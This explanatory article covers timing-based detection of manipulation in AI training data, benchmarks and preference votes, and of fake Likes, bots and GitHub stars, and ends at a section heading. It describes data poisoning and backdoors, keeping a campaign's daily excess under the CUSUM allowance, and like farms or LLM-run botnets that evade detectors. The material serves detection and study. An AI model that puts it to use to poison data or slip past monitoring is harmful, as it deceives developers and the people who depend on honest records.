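# Timing anomalies as signs of manipulation in AI training and evaluation data

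## What a timing anomaly is, and what an alarm can prove

A timing anomaly is a pattern in when events happen that differs from what one would expect from the record's own history or from comparable records. Computer-security specialists have searched logs for unusual behaviour since about 1980. The same approach applies to machine learning because the systems behind chatbots depend on three kinds of dated records: the data a model learns from, its test scores, and people's ratings of its answers. Someone could tamper with any of these to change how a model behaves or how good it appears to be. Tampering often involves many accounts or files at once, so it may leave a trace in the dates.

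The value of such a trace as evidence is less obvious. A thousand new ratings within an hour may come from one person running a script or from a thousand people who have just read the same news story.

### Who can write to the records

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text that developers largely copy from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page can, in principle, add to the training data. Data poisoning means adding, changing or removing training data in order to alter what a model learns. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts control over part of the training data among an attacker's basic capabilities, and includes the internet data used to train large models. The attacker may want to make a model worse overall, make it fail on a few chosen inputs or, more subtly, plant a backdoor, which is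 a pattern that produces a wrong answer whenever it appears in a later input. NIST traces the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, against systems that recognised computer worms and spam.

Test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and a rule for marking the answers. A score is a poor measure of ability if the model has already seen the questions. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close variants, in a model's training data. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) separates exact copies from reworded questions. Contamination is often unintentional. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how crawlers can pick up a benchmark's own files and blog posts that walk through the solutions, but also how developers can include the questions on purpose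 to climb a leaderboard. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks to code repositories and discussion forums, so the creators soon lose control over where the questions are.

Developers often produce the test scores for their own models. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) proposed a common format for test results in *Every Eval Ever* and built a public database that covers more than 22,000 models. Their format has a field for who ran the test: the model's developer, an independent party, or the contributor of the record.

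Human ratings are the easiest of these records for an outsider to reach. Preference data record which of two or more model answers a person preferred, or whether a person gave an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers, the data consist entirely of strangers' votes. Developers can use such votes to rank models or to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model towards answers that people prefer, or that a model of people's ratings scores highly.

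*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual procedure for training a chatbot on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give every answer a number r. The chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, so equal numbers mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher numbers. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers methods that skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. With either method, false votes can affect the chatbot's behaviour.

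### Which date is which

One item can carry several dates. The creation date is when someone wrote it, and the upload date is when someone put it on a site. The "first seen" date is when an outside observer, such as a web archive, first recorded it. The "collected" date is when a crawler or a researcher copied it into a dataset. These dates can be years apart, and an analyst who confuses them will mistake ordinary gaps for anomalies.

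For web text, the creation date is usually the least reliable. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) reports that many web servers are deliberately set to give a "last modified" date later than the true one, so that search engines keep coming back. Researchers therefore use the first-seen date instead. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of a large public collection of web text called C4, estimated when each page was created from the earliest date the Internet Archive had indexed it. However, the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses, and sometimes reached a page many months after its creation. Many datasets lack even this estimate. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that most of the large training collections whose dates it examined, including C4, recorded when a document entered the collection rather than when it was written.

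A recent case shows how this confusion produces false patterns. GDELT, a database that tracks news around the world, lost more than two weeks of records to an outage in June 2025. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) rebuilt 281,620 of the missing article records from web archives, keeping publication times separate from the times the archives captured the pages. For about 16% of the articles, the page gave a day but no usable hour. Most of those, 38,568 records, have timestamps in the first 15 minutes after midnight. Someone searching the data for coordinated publishing would find a large midnight spike that no publisher produced. In another 2.9% of records, the capture time is earlier than the recorded publication time, which Klimin attributes to possible extraction errors or later changes to the page. GDELT's own batch times are different again, lagging publication by a median of 129 minutes.

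Test results have a similar weakness. Batzner and colleagues' format requires the time the record was created but not the time the test ran. Their converter for one common testing tool fills in the record's date when the run's date is missing. Over 70% of the runs in the database came from one source, alphaXiv, and a bulk import of old results like that could easily be mistaken for a rush of new ones.

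Ratings are easier to check for timing anomalies. When LMSYS (2023), the group that started Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations from the site, each included the vote, a timestamp and an anonymised user ID. The ID matters nearly as much as the timestamp, because without it an analyst cannot tell one busy account from many quiet ones.

### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is a burst, a short period with far more events than usual. For example, people might download a dataset 20 times on a typical day, then 400 times in one afternoon. The threshold for a burst is a matter of choice. *Self-organization on social media* (2014) set it at double the baseline rate, with a higher level of burst at each further doubling.

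Lockstep is when many accounts repeatedly act on the same set of targets within the same short time windows, so detecting it requires account IDs as well as times. For example, fifty accounts might all vote for the same three models between 14:00 and 14:10 on Monday, then do the same on Wednesday and Friday. On a busy site, these votes may be too few to form a burst, but fifty unrelated people would rarely follow the same schedule by chance.

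In an activity mismatch, one measure rises without the related activity that normally rises with it. For example, a model's download count might climb from 1,000 to 100,000 in a week while nobody asks a question about it, reports a fault or builds anything on it. The increase in downloads alone might look like success, but it is odd without any of that other activity.

One timing anomaly specific to machine learning is a score gap at the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. If a model with a June cutoff solves 80% of the programming puzzles published in spring and only 50% of those published in autumn, the spring puzzles, or their solutions, may have been in its training data. Researchers call this pattern post-cutoff decay, and it counts as evidence only if the two sets of puzzles are equally hard. The cutoff is also less sharp than its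 name implies. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and a common source of training data, keeps collecting old material. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a 2023 snapshot held versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. In one public training set, RedPajama, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

### How a count becomes an alarm

To go from "that looks odd" to an alarm, someone has to fix a rule in advance. A standard one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which factories use to notice when a production process slips. For daily counts it reads:

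S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − mean − k)

x_t is the count on day t, "mean" is the usual daily count, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and keeps a running total of the excess. The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen level. For example, if the mean is 100, k is 10 and the alarm level is 100, only events beyond 110 a day add to S, which must pass 100 to set off the alarm.

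| Day | Count | Count minus 110 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | −12 | 0 |
| 3 | 180 | +70 | 70 |
| 4 | 175 | +65 | 135 (alarm) |

Neither busy day would have set off the alarm alone. Because the rule adds up evidence across days, it catches a lasting rise better than a simple daily limit does. The floor at zero matters just as much, because without it thirty ordinary days of 100 events each would push the total down to −300, and the two busy days would raise it only to −165.

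If the count is 109 every day, each day contributes −1, the total stays at its floor of zero, and the alarm never sounds, even though a year at this rate brings 3,285 more events than usual. At 111 a day, the total grows by one a day and passes the alarm level on day 101. A slow campaign can therefore go undetected indefinitely if its daily excess is below the allowance, or for months if it is slightly above.

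A smaller allowance or a lower alarm level would catch more, but it would also raise more false alarms. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) describes the usual way to choose these settings, which is for the user to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. This is measured by how long the rule runs on average before raising an alarm when the data hasn't changed. The correct setting depends on the user's tolerance for false alarms.

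The mean must also account for the time of week. News sites publish more at noon on a Monday than at four on a Sunday morning, so a single average would flag every working week. Klimin estimated the missing GDELT volumes from a separate average for each quarter-hour of the week. The three Mondays on record had 1,291, 1,070 and 1,061 articles in the quarter-hour from noon, which gives an expected count of 1,140.7. If the baseline keeps updating itself and 109 a day goes on long enough, 109 becomes the new normal and the limit moves up with it. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) lists this among the known problems of anomaly detection, since an attacker may train the system to treat the attack as normal.

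### How many alarms are right

Even a well-tuned detector can be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are fraudulent. This percentage is the base rate, the proportion of all cases that are manipulated. The detector catches 80% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 4,000 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 of the 995,000 honest ones. About 29% of those 13,950 flags are correct.

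People tend to find this surprising because a 1% error rate sounds small, but it applies to honest accounts, which outnumber fraudulent ones 199 to 1. For the same reason, a more sensitive detector hardly helps. Even catching every fraudulent account would raise the share of correct flags to only about 33%. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% of honest accounts would instead raise it to 80%.

Axelsson made this argument about break-ins on a small computer network, where the base rate is far lower still. The network produces a million log entries a day, including about ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector flags every intrusion entry and only one in 100,000 innocent entries, two-thirds of its alarms will be correct. If it flags one in 1,000 innocent entries, only about 2% will be correct, and Axelsson expects that the person on duty will have stopped checking them.

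A flag is thus a reason to look at an account. Punishing all 13,950 flagged account holders in the example would punish more than two honest people for every fraudster. The absence of a flag is much more informative about any single account, since only about one in a thousand unflagged accounts is fraudulent, but that still leaves 1,000 fraudsters undetected.

These calculations require ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which cases were manipulated. Without it, nobody can know that a detector catches 80% of manipulated cases. The base rate is usually a guess too, and the result depends heavily on it. If 5% of accounts were fraudulent instead of 0.5%, about 81% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

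### Drift, and what an anomaly leaves open

Honest data also drift, which means that the data or user behaviour changes over time without manipulation. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats each observation as an input X with a label y, drawn from a probability distribution p_t(X, y) that may depend on the time t. It defines "concept drift" as a difference between the distributions at two times. For a chatbot's ratings, this could mean that users start to ask about different things, or that they come to prefer shorter answers to the same questions. The definition does not specify a cause, so a stream of ratings that someone has poisoned can also satisfy it.

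The shape of the change also doesn't show whether someone manipulated the data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic and new market regulations as causes of sudden drift, and slowly changing tastes as a cause of gradual drift. The 109-a-day campaign would appear as a slight and lasting rise.

AI records contain many innocent jumps. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (Kraishan, 2025) followed 138 AI projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and star projects they like. Star counts were flat until someone posted a link on Hacker News, a popular news forum for programmers. Projects then gained an average of 121 stars within 24 hours and 289 within a week, though a few very popular projects pull up these averages and the typical project gained much less. A CUSUM alarm set on the flat period would go off for many of these launches. The time of the forum post offers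 an explanation that the star counts alone could not. It does not rule out that somebody also bought stars that day, when the real surge would help hide them.

Changes in the measuring equipment can look like changes in the thing measured. Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, officially launched a new interface on 27 May 2025. When LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations, it compared those from before and after the switch. Anyone who finds a shift in the votes around that date should consider the new interface before suspecting the voters. Different testing software can also change a model's benchmark score. Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same exam-style benchmark because the testing software differed.

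Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, go further and argue that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. Most detectors compare two stretches of a record, and the result depends on where the analyst cuts. In their example, the average of a measurement climbs steadily throughout the record. If the analyst cuts the record in the middle, each half mixes earlier values with later ones, so neither half matches the true state at its end of the record. An alarm then marks a difference between two samples that the analyst chose. They add that in practice nobody can usually check whether a real change caused the alarm, and that the alarm gives little information about what changed. Their argument applies most strongly to slow change. When a count goes from 100 to 180 overnight, almost any reasonable cut will show the jump, and the open question is what caused it.

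Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, found that existing drift detectors could not tell real drift from drift that an attacker fakes by injecting false data. A system that treats fake drift as real will retrain on the false data, and false data can also slow its response to real drift. Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector that learns what the current data look like and is robust to corrupted examples, and it performed well in their experiments. But they had injected the false data themselves, so they knew which examples were false. The operator of a live platform has no such labels when an alarm goes off, and has to look beyond the timestamps to the accounts involved or the content they posted to identify false data.

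## Fake likes and automated accounts on social networks

Facebook had no such labels either when it set out to remove fake Likes in the early 2010s. A Like raises a page's public count and can help its posts reach more people, so sellers on sites such as eBay offered Likes in bulk. Nobody can tell from a single Like whether the person behind it cares about the page.

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that detects fake Likes using only who Liked what, and when. It relies on sellers having to reuse accounts. An account can Like a page only once, so a seller needs 1,000 accounts to deliver 1,000 Likes. Facebook's other defences make accounts hard to fake or steal, so the seller has to use the same ones for many customers, and those accounts end up Liking the same pages at about the same times.

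### The lockstep condition

Beutel and colleagues treat the data as a graph with accounts on one side and pages on the other. Each Like is a line from an account to a page, and each line carries a time. Their definition of lockstep has four settings:

- n is the smallest number of accounts that counts as a group.
- m is the smallest number of pages.
- Δt is the tolerance in time.
- ρ is the share of the group's pages that each account has to match.

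At least n accounts and m pages are in lockstep if one can choose a central time t_j for each page j so that every account i in the group satisfies

|L_ij − t_j| ≤ Δt for at least a share ρ of the pages,

where L_ij is the time at which account i Liked page j. The window around each central time is therefore 2Δt wide.

For example, suppose that n and m are both 3, Δt is 30 minutes and ρ is two-thirds. Three accounts Like three pages at these times:

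| Account | Page X | Page Y | Page Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday 14:00 | Wednesday 09:05 | Friday 20:10 |
| B | Monday 14:20 | Wednesday 09:30 | no Like |
| C | Monday 14:35 | no Like | Friday 20:40 |

One-hour windows centred on 14:18 on Monday, 09:18 on Wednesday and 20:25 on Friday contain every Like in the table. Account A matches on all three pages, and B and C match on two each, so the accounts are in lockstep. If ρ were set to 1, accounts would have to match on every page. B and C would then fail, and a seller could avoid detection by having each account skip a page occasionally.

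The windows for pages X and Z are four days apart, but this makes no difference because each page has its own window. Likes from Monday still count against the accounts on Friday, or six months later. Earlier methods put one window around the whole group, so a seller could wait for it to pass and the earlier Likes would no longer count.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) restates the condition for stars on code repositories, with two changes. Δt is now the full width of the window, and ρ sets how many of the accounts must star each repository, rather than how many of the repositories each account must star. The second change can alter which groups meet the condition. If A and B had Liked all three pages on time and C had Liked none, each page would still have Likes from two of the three accounts. The group would therefore meet the restated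 condition, but it would fail the original because C had Liked none of the pages.

### Growing a group from one Like

No computer can check every combination of accounts, because even 1,000 accounts contain more than 10^41 different groups of 20. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the graph grows.

CopyCatch instead starts from Likes picked at random and grows a group around each one. Suppose it picks B's Like of page X, on Monday at 14:20. In outline, the program first collects everyone who Liked X within 30 minutes of that Like. This gives A, B and C, but also D, a real fan who Liked the page at 14:10. The program then looks for other pages that these accounts Liked at about the same time as each other. It finds Y, Liked by A and B, and Z, Liked by A and C. It moves each page's central time to the average time of the Likes captured for that page and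 counts the matches again. D matches only X, one of the three pages, and drops out. Another round changes nothing, and the search ends with A, B and C.

This greedy search takes whatever improvement is available in each round, so it may miss a better group elsewhere. Beutel and colleagues proved that one version never gets a worse result from one round to the next, so its result must eventually stop changing. Facebook used a faster version without that guarantee because it can run thousands of searches in parallel. In tests, its results stopped changing after a few rounds.

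The search's random starting points matter more than its greedy method. In one experiment, Beutel and colleagues planted 20 attacks at a time in an artificial network of 410 million Likes, then ran the search once, starting from 5,000 random Likes. It caught nearly all the attackers when the attacks were large and flagged no innocent accounts, but it had trouble detecting attacks at the minimum size of 50 accounts and 25 pages.

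The chance of starting in the right place explains much of that difference. An attack of the minimum size contains about 1,190 Likes, so 5,000 random picks have roughly a 1 in 70 chance of hitting it. The largest attacks, with 1,000 accounts and 500 pages, contain about 475,000 Likes each, so the same number of picks will hit each of them about six times on average. Beutel and colleagues suggest that a few more runs would catch most of the attackers that one run misses. This is plausible for medium-sized attacks, but the smallest would need nearly 50 runs for an even chance of being found.

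### What Facebook found

Beutel and colleagues ran the search 20 times on a real dataset of 3.3 billion Likes, with 1,000 random starts in each run. After the eleventh run, an average of only 13% of the accounts caught in each run were new. They conclude that they had probably found most of the attacks. But random starts favour large groups, so the result could also mean that the search had found the large groups and missed many small ones.

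In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 of the flagged groups, chosen at random, and concluded that all 22 had produced Likes by deceit. Five groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions caused the Likes in 13 groups, stolen passwords in two, malware in the operating system in one, and social engineering (tricking people into co-operating) in one.

This is good evidence that the flagged groups were usually guilty, although the sample is small. If one in ten flagged groups were innocent, a random sample of 22 would still contain only guilty groups about 10% of the time. The investigation also gives no estimate of how many guilty groups went undetected. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge there is no ground truth for whether an individual Like is legitimate.

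In 17 of the 22 groups, the cause was not fake accounts, and many of the account holders were presumably real people who did not know what their browser was doing. Facebook removed some of the Likes that the flagged accounts had made in the previous month and barred the accounts from Liking pages for the next month. Deleting the Likes was reasonable whoever owned the accounts, but the ban also punished victims.

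### Actions that an account can repeat

CopyCatch relies on the rule that an account can Like a page only once. Accounts can log in or upload photos repeatedly, and the computation CopyCatch needs grows very quickly if it has to allow for repeats. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system built to handle such actions. One case that motivated it involved 450 Facebook accounts that uploaded spam photos for diet pills. Over a week, the accounts switched together among a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were scattered across the week and came from many more addresses.

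SynchroTrap records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which is something the attacker cannot easily vary. The constraint is the IP address for logins and photo uploads, and the page or person on the receiving end for Likes and follows. Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

SynchroTrap then measures how much two accounts' records overlap. It computes their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of matched actions divided by the total number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair once. If one account has 10 actions in a week, another has 8, and 6 of them match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. An account that does many other things will have a low similarity to its partners even if it joins them for a few actions.

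SynchroTrap then links every pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Two accounts can end up in one cluster without resembling each other, if a chain of similar accounts connects them. This helps it find loosely organised campaigns, but it could also include an innocent account. To reduce that risk, Cao and colleagues acted only on large clusters, after Facebook's security team had found that nearly every account in clusters of more than 200 was malicious. They also cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by each of the other accounts in the cluster, so the owner's own actions on a hijacked account could remain.

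In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples to estimate precision, the share of flagged accounts that were malicious.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts flagged | Precision in samples | Accounts other Facebook systems had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
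| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Installing an app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | no earlier system |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | no earlier system |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |

For the three kinds of action that Facebook already policed, about 87% of the flagged accounts had not been detected before. Facebook's older systems looked for abrupt changes in activity, so they could miss accounts that were each fairly quiet but acted together. This is strong evidence that looking for lockstep behavior can find accounts that a search for bursts misses.

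The precision figures warrant a little more caution because Cao and colleagues do not report how many accounts the specialists inspected. For app installs, they classify the malicious accounts as 42.9% malware, 28.6% fake accounts, 21.4% social engineering and 7.1% other causes. These percentages match 6, 4, 3 and 1 out of 14, so the sample may have been as small as 14 accounts. The specialists also worked for the company that ran the detector, although they were probably the only people with enough data to inspect the accounts.

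### The gaps between one account's posts

Both Facebook systems need a group. Costa's team asked whether the timing of a single account's posts is enough to tell a person from a bot, an account that software operates. Costa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *RSC*, studied 20 million comments by 21,198 Reddit users and 16 million tweets by 6,790 Twitter users. They looked only at the gaps between consecutive posts and found four patterns:

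- Very long gaps are more common than they would be if people posted at random times.
- Gaps on Twitter cluster around two typical lengths, about a minute and about three hours, because people post in sessions and then take a break.
- There are spikes at certain longer gaps, including 24 and 48 hours, which the researchers attribute to daily sleep.
- A short gap tends to follow a short gap, and a long one a long one.

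The standard model of random events, the Poisson process, reproduces none of these patterns. Costa and colleagues built one that reproduces all four, called Rest-Sleep-and-Comment. Its basic ingredient is a waiting time that depends on the previous one:

average length of next gap = a × previous gap + b

The actual gap is a random draw from an exponential distribution with that average. If a is 0.7 and b is 10 minutes, the next gap averages 52 minutes after a one-hour gap and a little over 11 minutes after a two-minute gap.

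A simulated user moves between an active state, with short waits and a chance of posting after each, and a resting state, with longer waits and no posts. The simulation also tracks the time of day, and if the user is resting at bedtime, they fall asleep and do not post until morning. The two waking states produce the two typical gap lengths between posts, and the sleeping state produces the daily spikes.

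To test an account, the detector counts the gaps between its posts by length, using wider bins for longer gaps. It then simulates the same number of posts with the model and counts those gaps in the same way. The distance between the account and the model is the sum over all bins of |c_i − č_i|, where c_i is the account's count in bin i and č_i is the simulated count. A bot that posts every 30 minutes, day and night, would have all its gaps in one bin, which would put it far from the model. A classifier trained on labelled accounts sets the distance threshold for identifying an account as a bot.

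The researchers labelled accounts by hand as human or bot, which gave them 1,963 people and 37 bots on Reddit, and 1,353 people and 64 bots on Twitter. They trained the detector on half of each set and tested it on the other half. It found over 70% of the bots on Twitter with a precision above 94%, and over 47% of those on Reddit with a precision above 96%. These are good results for a method that doesn't use the text of posts, but the Reddit test half had only 18 or 19 bots, of which the detector found about nine.

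The method also needs a long record of each account's activity. The Twitter accounts in the study averaged more than 2,300 tweets each. An account created to cast one vote has no gaps between actions to measure, so a thousand such accounts can be detected only as a group.

### Series that are slightly out of step

Accounts under common control do not always act in the same second. Software may work through a list of accounts one by one, or a network may delay some of the posts. DeBot, a system designed for Twitter (Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen, 2016), allows for these small differences in timing when it compares the activity of accounts.

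Suppose one account posts at 0, 60 and 200 seconds, and another at 3, 62 and 205. A second-by-second comparison shows no matches. DeBot uses a "warped" correlation, which lets parts of one series stretch or shrink in time before the comparison. The shift can then differ from post to post, and a tolerance of five seconds is enough to line up all three pairs. Three matches could still be a coincidence, but Chavoshi and colleagues assume that people cannot stay closely synchronised for long, so accounts that do are most likely bots.

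Comparing every pair of accounts would take too long, since a million accounts form almost 500 billion pairs. DeBot instead hashes each account's activity series into a short code. Series with similar timing tend to get the same code, even if one lags slightly, so the system can focus on accounts that share a code. It requires no labelled examples and, unlike CopyCatch, does not require the accounts to share a target.

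Chavoshi and colleagues report that DeBot detected thousands of bots a day with 94% precision and had collected about 544,868 by September 2016. If the precision was the same throughout, around 33,000 of those accounts were not bots. DeBot also detects automation rather than bad intent. A newspaper might use software to post each headline from several regional accounts at once, and DeBot would correctly label those accounts as automated even though they deceive nobody.

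Later work from the same university returned to individual accounts. Chavoshi (2018), in *Mining Temporal Activity Patterns On Social Media*, used deep learning to classify users from their timing. Hamooni and Mueen helped catalogue repeated patterns, unusual stretches and bursts in the activity of Twitter bots. They also identified a small set of indicators that separated bots from people with high precision.

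### Campaigns that slow down

Lockstep detection gives sellers a reason to work more slowly. Beutel and colleagues calculated how much this would cost them, using example limits of 20 accounts, 5 pages and a one-week window, since Facebook keeps its real settings secret. Consider a seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers who delivers as many Likes as possible to one page after another. The first four pages can get 1,000 Likes each. From the fifth page on, a twentieth Like within the week would complete the forbidden pattern, so each of the remaining 96 pages can get only 19. The total is

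4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes

instead of the 100,000 that the customers ordered. After that, each page can gain fewer than 20 Likes a week, or about three a day. Beutel and colleagues call this multi-user rate limiting. A limit on each account separately could never be so strict, because an ordinary person may well Like five pages in a week.

The calculation assumes that Facebook catches every group that meets the condition, although a random search misses some. It also assumes that the seller uses a simple strategy. Finding the seller's best strategy is a version of a problem that the mathematician Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951, and Beutel and colleagues found that the best general bound was too loose to be informative at realistic settings.

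Cao and colleagues derive a limit for SynchroTrap that holds for any strategy, but it is far too high to matter. The number of malicious accounts that can act on one target is limited to the number of ways to choose half of the time windows in the period. For a week, which has 168 one-hour windows, the limit is above 10^49 accounts.

The economic argument is more persuasive. Cao and colleagues point out that attackers rent computers by the hour or use infected machines that may go offline. Their customers want a certain number of Likes or friends within a few days or weeks. A seller who spreads an order over six months has to keep the accounts active for longer and will lose impatient customers.

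According to He and colleagues, Ikram and colleagues showed that "like farms", businesses that sell Facebook Likes, could evade detectors that look for lockstep behavior by imitating realistic activity and avoiding bursts. This is the clearest evidence against treating an absence of lockstep as a sign of honesty. SynchroTrap's 99% precision doesn't weaken that evidence, because precision covers only the accounts the system flagged, not the fake accounts it missed.

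Widening the window would catch slower farms, but it would also produce more chance matches between honest people. If honest people Like pages independently, doubling the window roughly doubles the chance that two of them match on a given page. For two people who have Liked the same five pages, the chance of a match on all five increases about 32-fold. The operator can compensate by requiring more accounts or more pages, but would then miss smaller campaigns.

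### Innocent synchrony

Honest people sometimes act together. If a fan club asked its members to Like five new pages in one week, one each evening at eight, 20 members who did so would meet the lockstep condition under the example limits above.

SynchroTrap's similarity measure offers some protection. If two members each Like 40 pages that week and share only the club's five, their similarity is 5 / 75, or about 7%. Two hired accounts that Liked only those five pages would score 100%, but so would two teenagers who opened accounts that week just to support the singer. Timing alone cannot separate these cases, because Facebook's rule depends on whether a person is truly interested in the page.

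Shared internet connections can also make unrelated users look coordinated. Cao and colleagues found that most IP addresses had fewer than 100 users logging in on a given day, but a few had more than 100,000. Thousands of strangers will log in from one of these busy addresses within the same hour. SynchroTrap requires similar behaviour over a longer period, such as a week, which removes most one-off coincidences. People who log in from the same office at nine every working day are harder to rule out because their logins coincide repeatedly.

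It is not clear how often such people are flagged. None of the 22 groups that Facebook investigated was a crowd of honest users. In the SynchroTrap samples, 1% of the accounts flagged for Likes were not malicious, but Cao and colleagues do not describe them. If that rate applied to all 730,000 accounts, about 7,300 would be wrongly flagged in a month.

### Bot scores and the labels behind them

Outside researchers rarely have a platform's private data, and many have relied on Botometer, a public tool that scored Twitter accounts on how bot-like they were. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017) describes the framework behind it, which combines more than a thousand features of an account, including its friends, language and timing of activity. The framework was trained on a public set of known Twitter bots and on accounts labelled by hand.

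Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. They collected scores for three months, in English and German. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and they varied over time, so an account could be classified as human one week and as a bot another. Even with cautious thresholds, the tool misclassified some humans as bots and some bots as humans. A study that uses it to count bots in a political debate may therefore count many people as bots, especially when real bots are rare.

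Their criticism applies more to methods like that of Costa and colleagues, who needed labels both to set their threshold and to measure their success, than to CopyCatch or SynchroTrap. Those two look for a specific joint pattern and do not learn from labelled accounts, so the criticism does not apply to them directly.

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays et al., 2023) found that simple rules using only a few features did almost as well as the most advanced detectors on most public datasets of labelled accounts. Detectors trained on some datasets did poorly on others. The paper concludes that high scores largely reflect how each dataset's makers collected and labelled the accounts. For example, if all the bots in a dataset came from one spam campaign and all the humans were volunteers, a detector could score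 highly by recognising that campaign.

Tests of timing detectors also risk circularity. A person who labels accounts by hand may well treat round-the-clock posting as a sign of a bot. A timing detector would then agree with the labels partly because both used the same clue, and bots with more human schedules would be mislabeled as human.

### Accounts that language models run

Language models let bots avoid repeating the same few sentences, which was one of the older clues for detecting them. *Anatomy of an AI-powered Malicious Social Botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. Detectors of machine-written text failed to distinguish these accounts from people, but their coordination revealed them because they formed a dense cluster and replied to and reposted one another.

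*BotHash* (2025) also ignores the wording of posts. It turns each account's activity into a string of characters, an approach known as digital DNA. A simple version might use A for a new post, C for a reply and T for a repost, so an account's history might read ACCTA. The program then looks for labelled accounts with similar strings, using a quick estimate of how much two sets overlap. Improving a bot's writing would not change its string if the sequence of posts, replies and reposts stayed the same. This simple version records the order of actions but not the time between them, so its success would not show that clock times still separate bots from people. *BotHash* also depends on labelled accounts, which exposes it to the problem that Hays and colleagues identified.

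Whether timing still reveals automated accounts probably depends on what sets their schedule. If a fixed script sets it and a language model only writes the text, the gaps between posts look the same as before. A model that runs the whole account could instead answer messages as they arrive and stay quiet at night, which would weaken a detector like that of Costa and colleagues. Group methods are more likely to keep working, because the pressures Cao and colleagues describe do not come from the writing. For example, a customer who wants 10,000 Likes by Friday still needs thousands of accounts to act on the same page before then.

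## Fake stars on GitHub and a fake model on Hugging Face

Sellers of GitHub stars work to similar deadlines. Users give stars to repositories, each of which holds one project's files and their history. In July 2024, He and colleagues found sellers charging from about $0.10 to $2 a star, most with a minimum order of 50 or 100 stars. Several promised delivery within hours, and the slowest quoted 7 to 30 days. Programmers use star counts to decide which code to build on, and some investors use them to judge start-ups, even though the counts correlate only moderately with actual use.

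Hao He and colleagues built a detector called StarScout and ran it on GHArchive, a public record of activity on GitHub. The record includes 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024, with the account, repository and time for each. Few platforms publish such complete data. Beutel and colleagues, for example, needed Facebook's private data to study Likes.

### Two signatures in the star record

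The low-activity signature is an account that has starred exactly one repository and done at most one other thing on GitHub, in the same repository on the same day. Sellers who use throwaway accounts create thousands of accounts like this, but a student who joins GitHub to star a friend's project and never comes back also fits the pattern. StarScout therefore ignores it unless at least 50 such accounts starred the same repository. He and colleagues chose 50 because it is a common minimum order for purchased stars.

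To find accounts that sellers reuse, StarScout runs CopyCatch, which searches for accounts that star the same repositories around the same time. It looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Thirty days covers the slowest delivery that sellers offer, and requiring ten repositories offsets the extra coincidences that such a long window allows. The search covers six months at a time, with a three-month overlap between consecutive periods. It would miss a group of accounts that served fewer than ten customers in every period.

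Together the two searches produced about 6.0 million suspected fake stars, 4.93 million from lockstep and 1.06 million from low activity.

### Separating customers from camouflage

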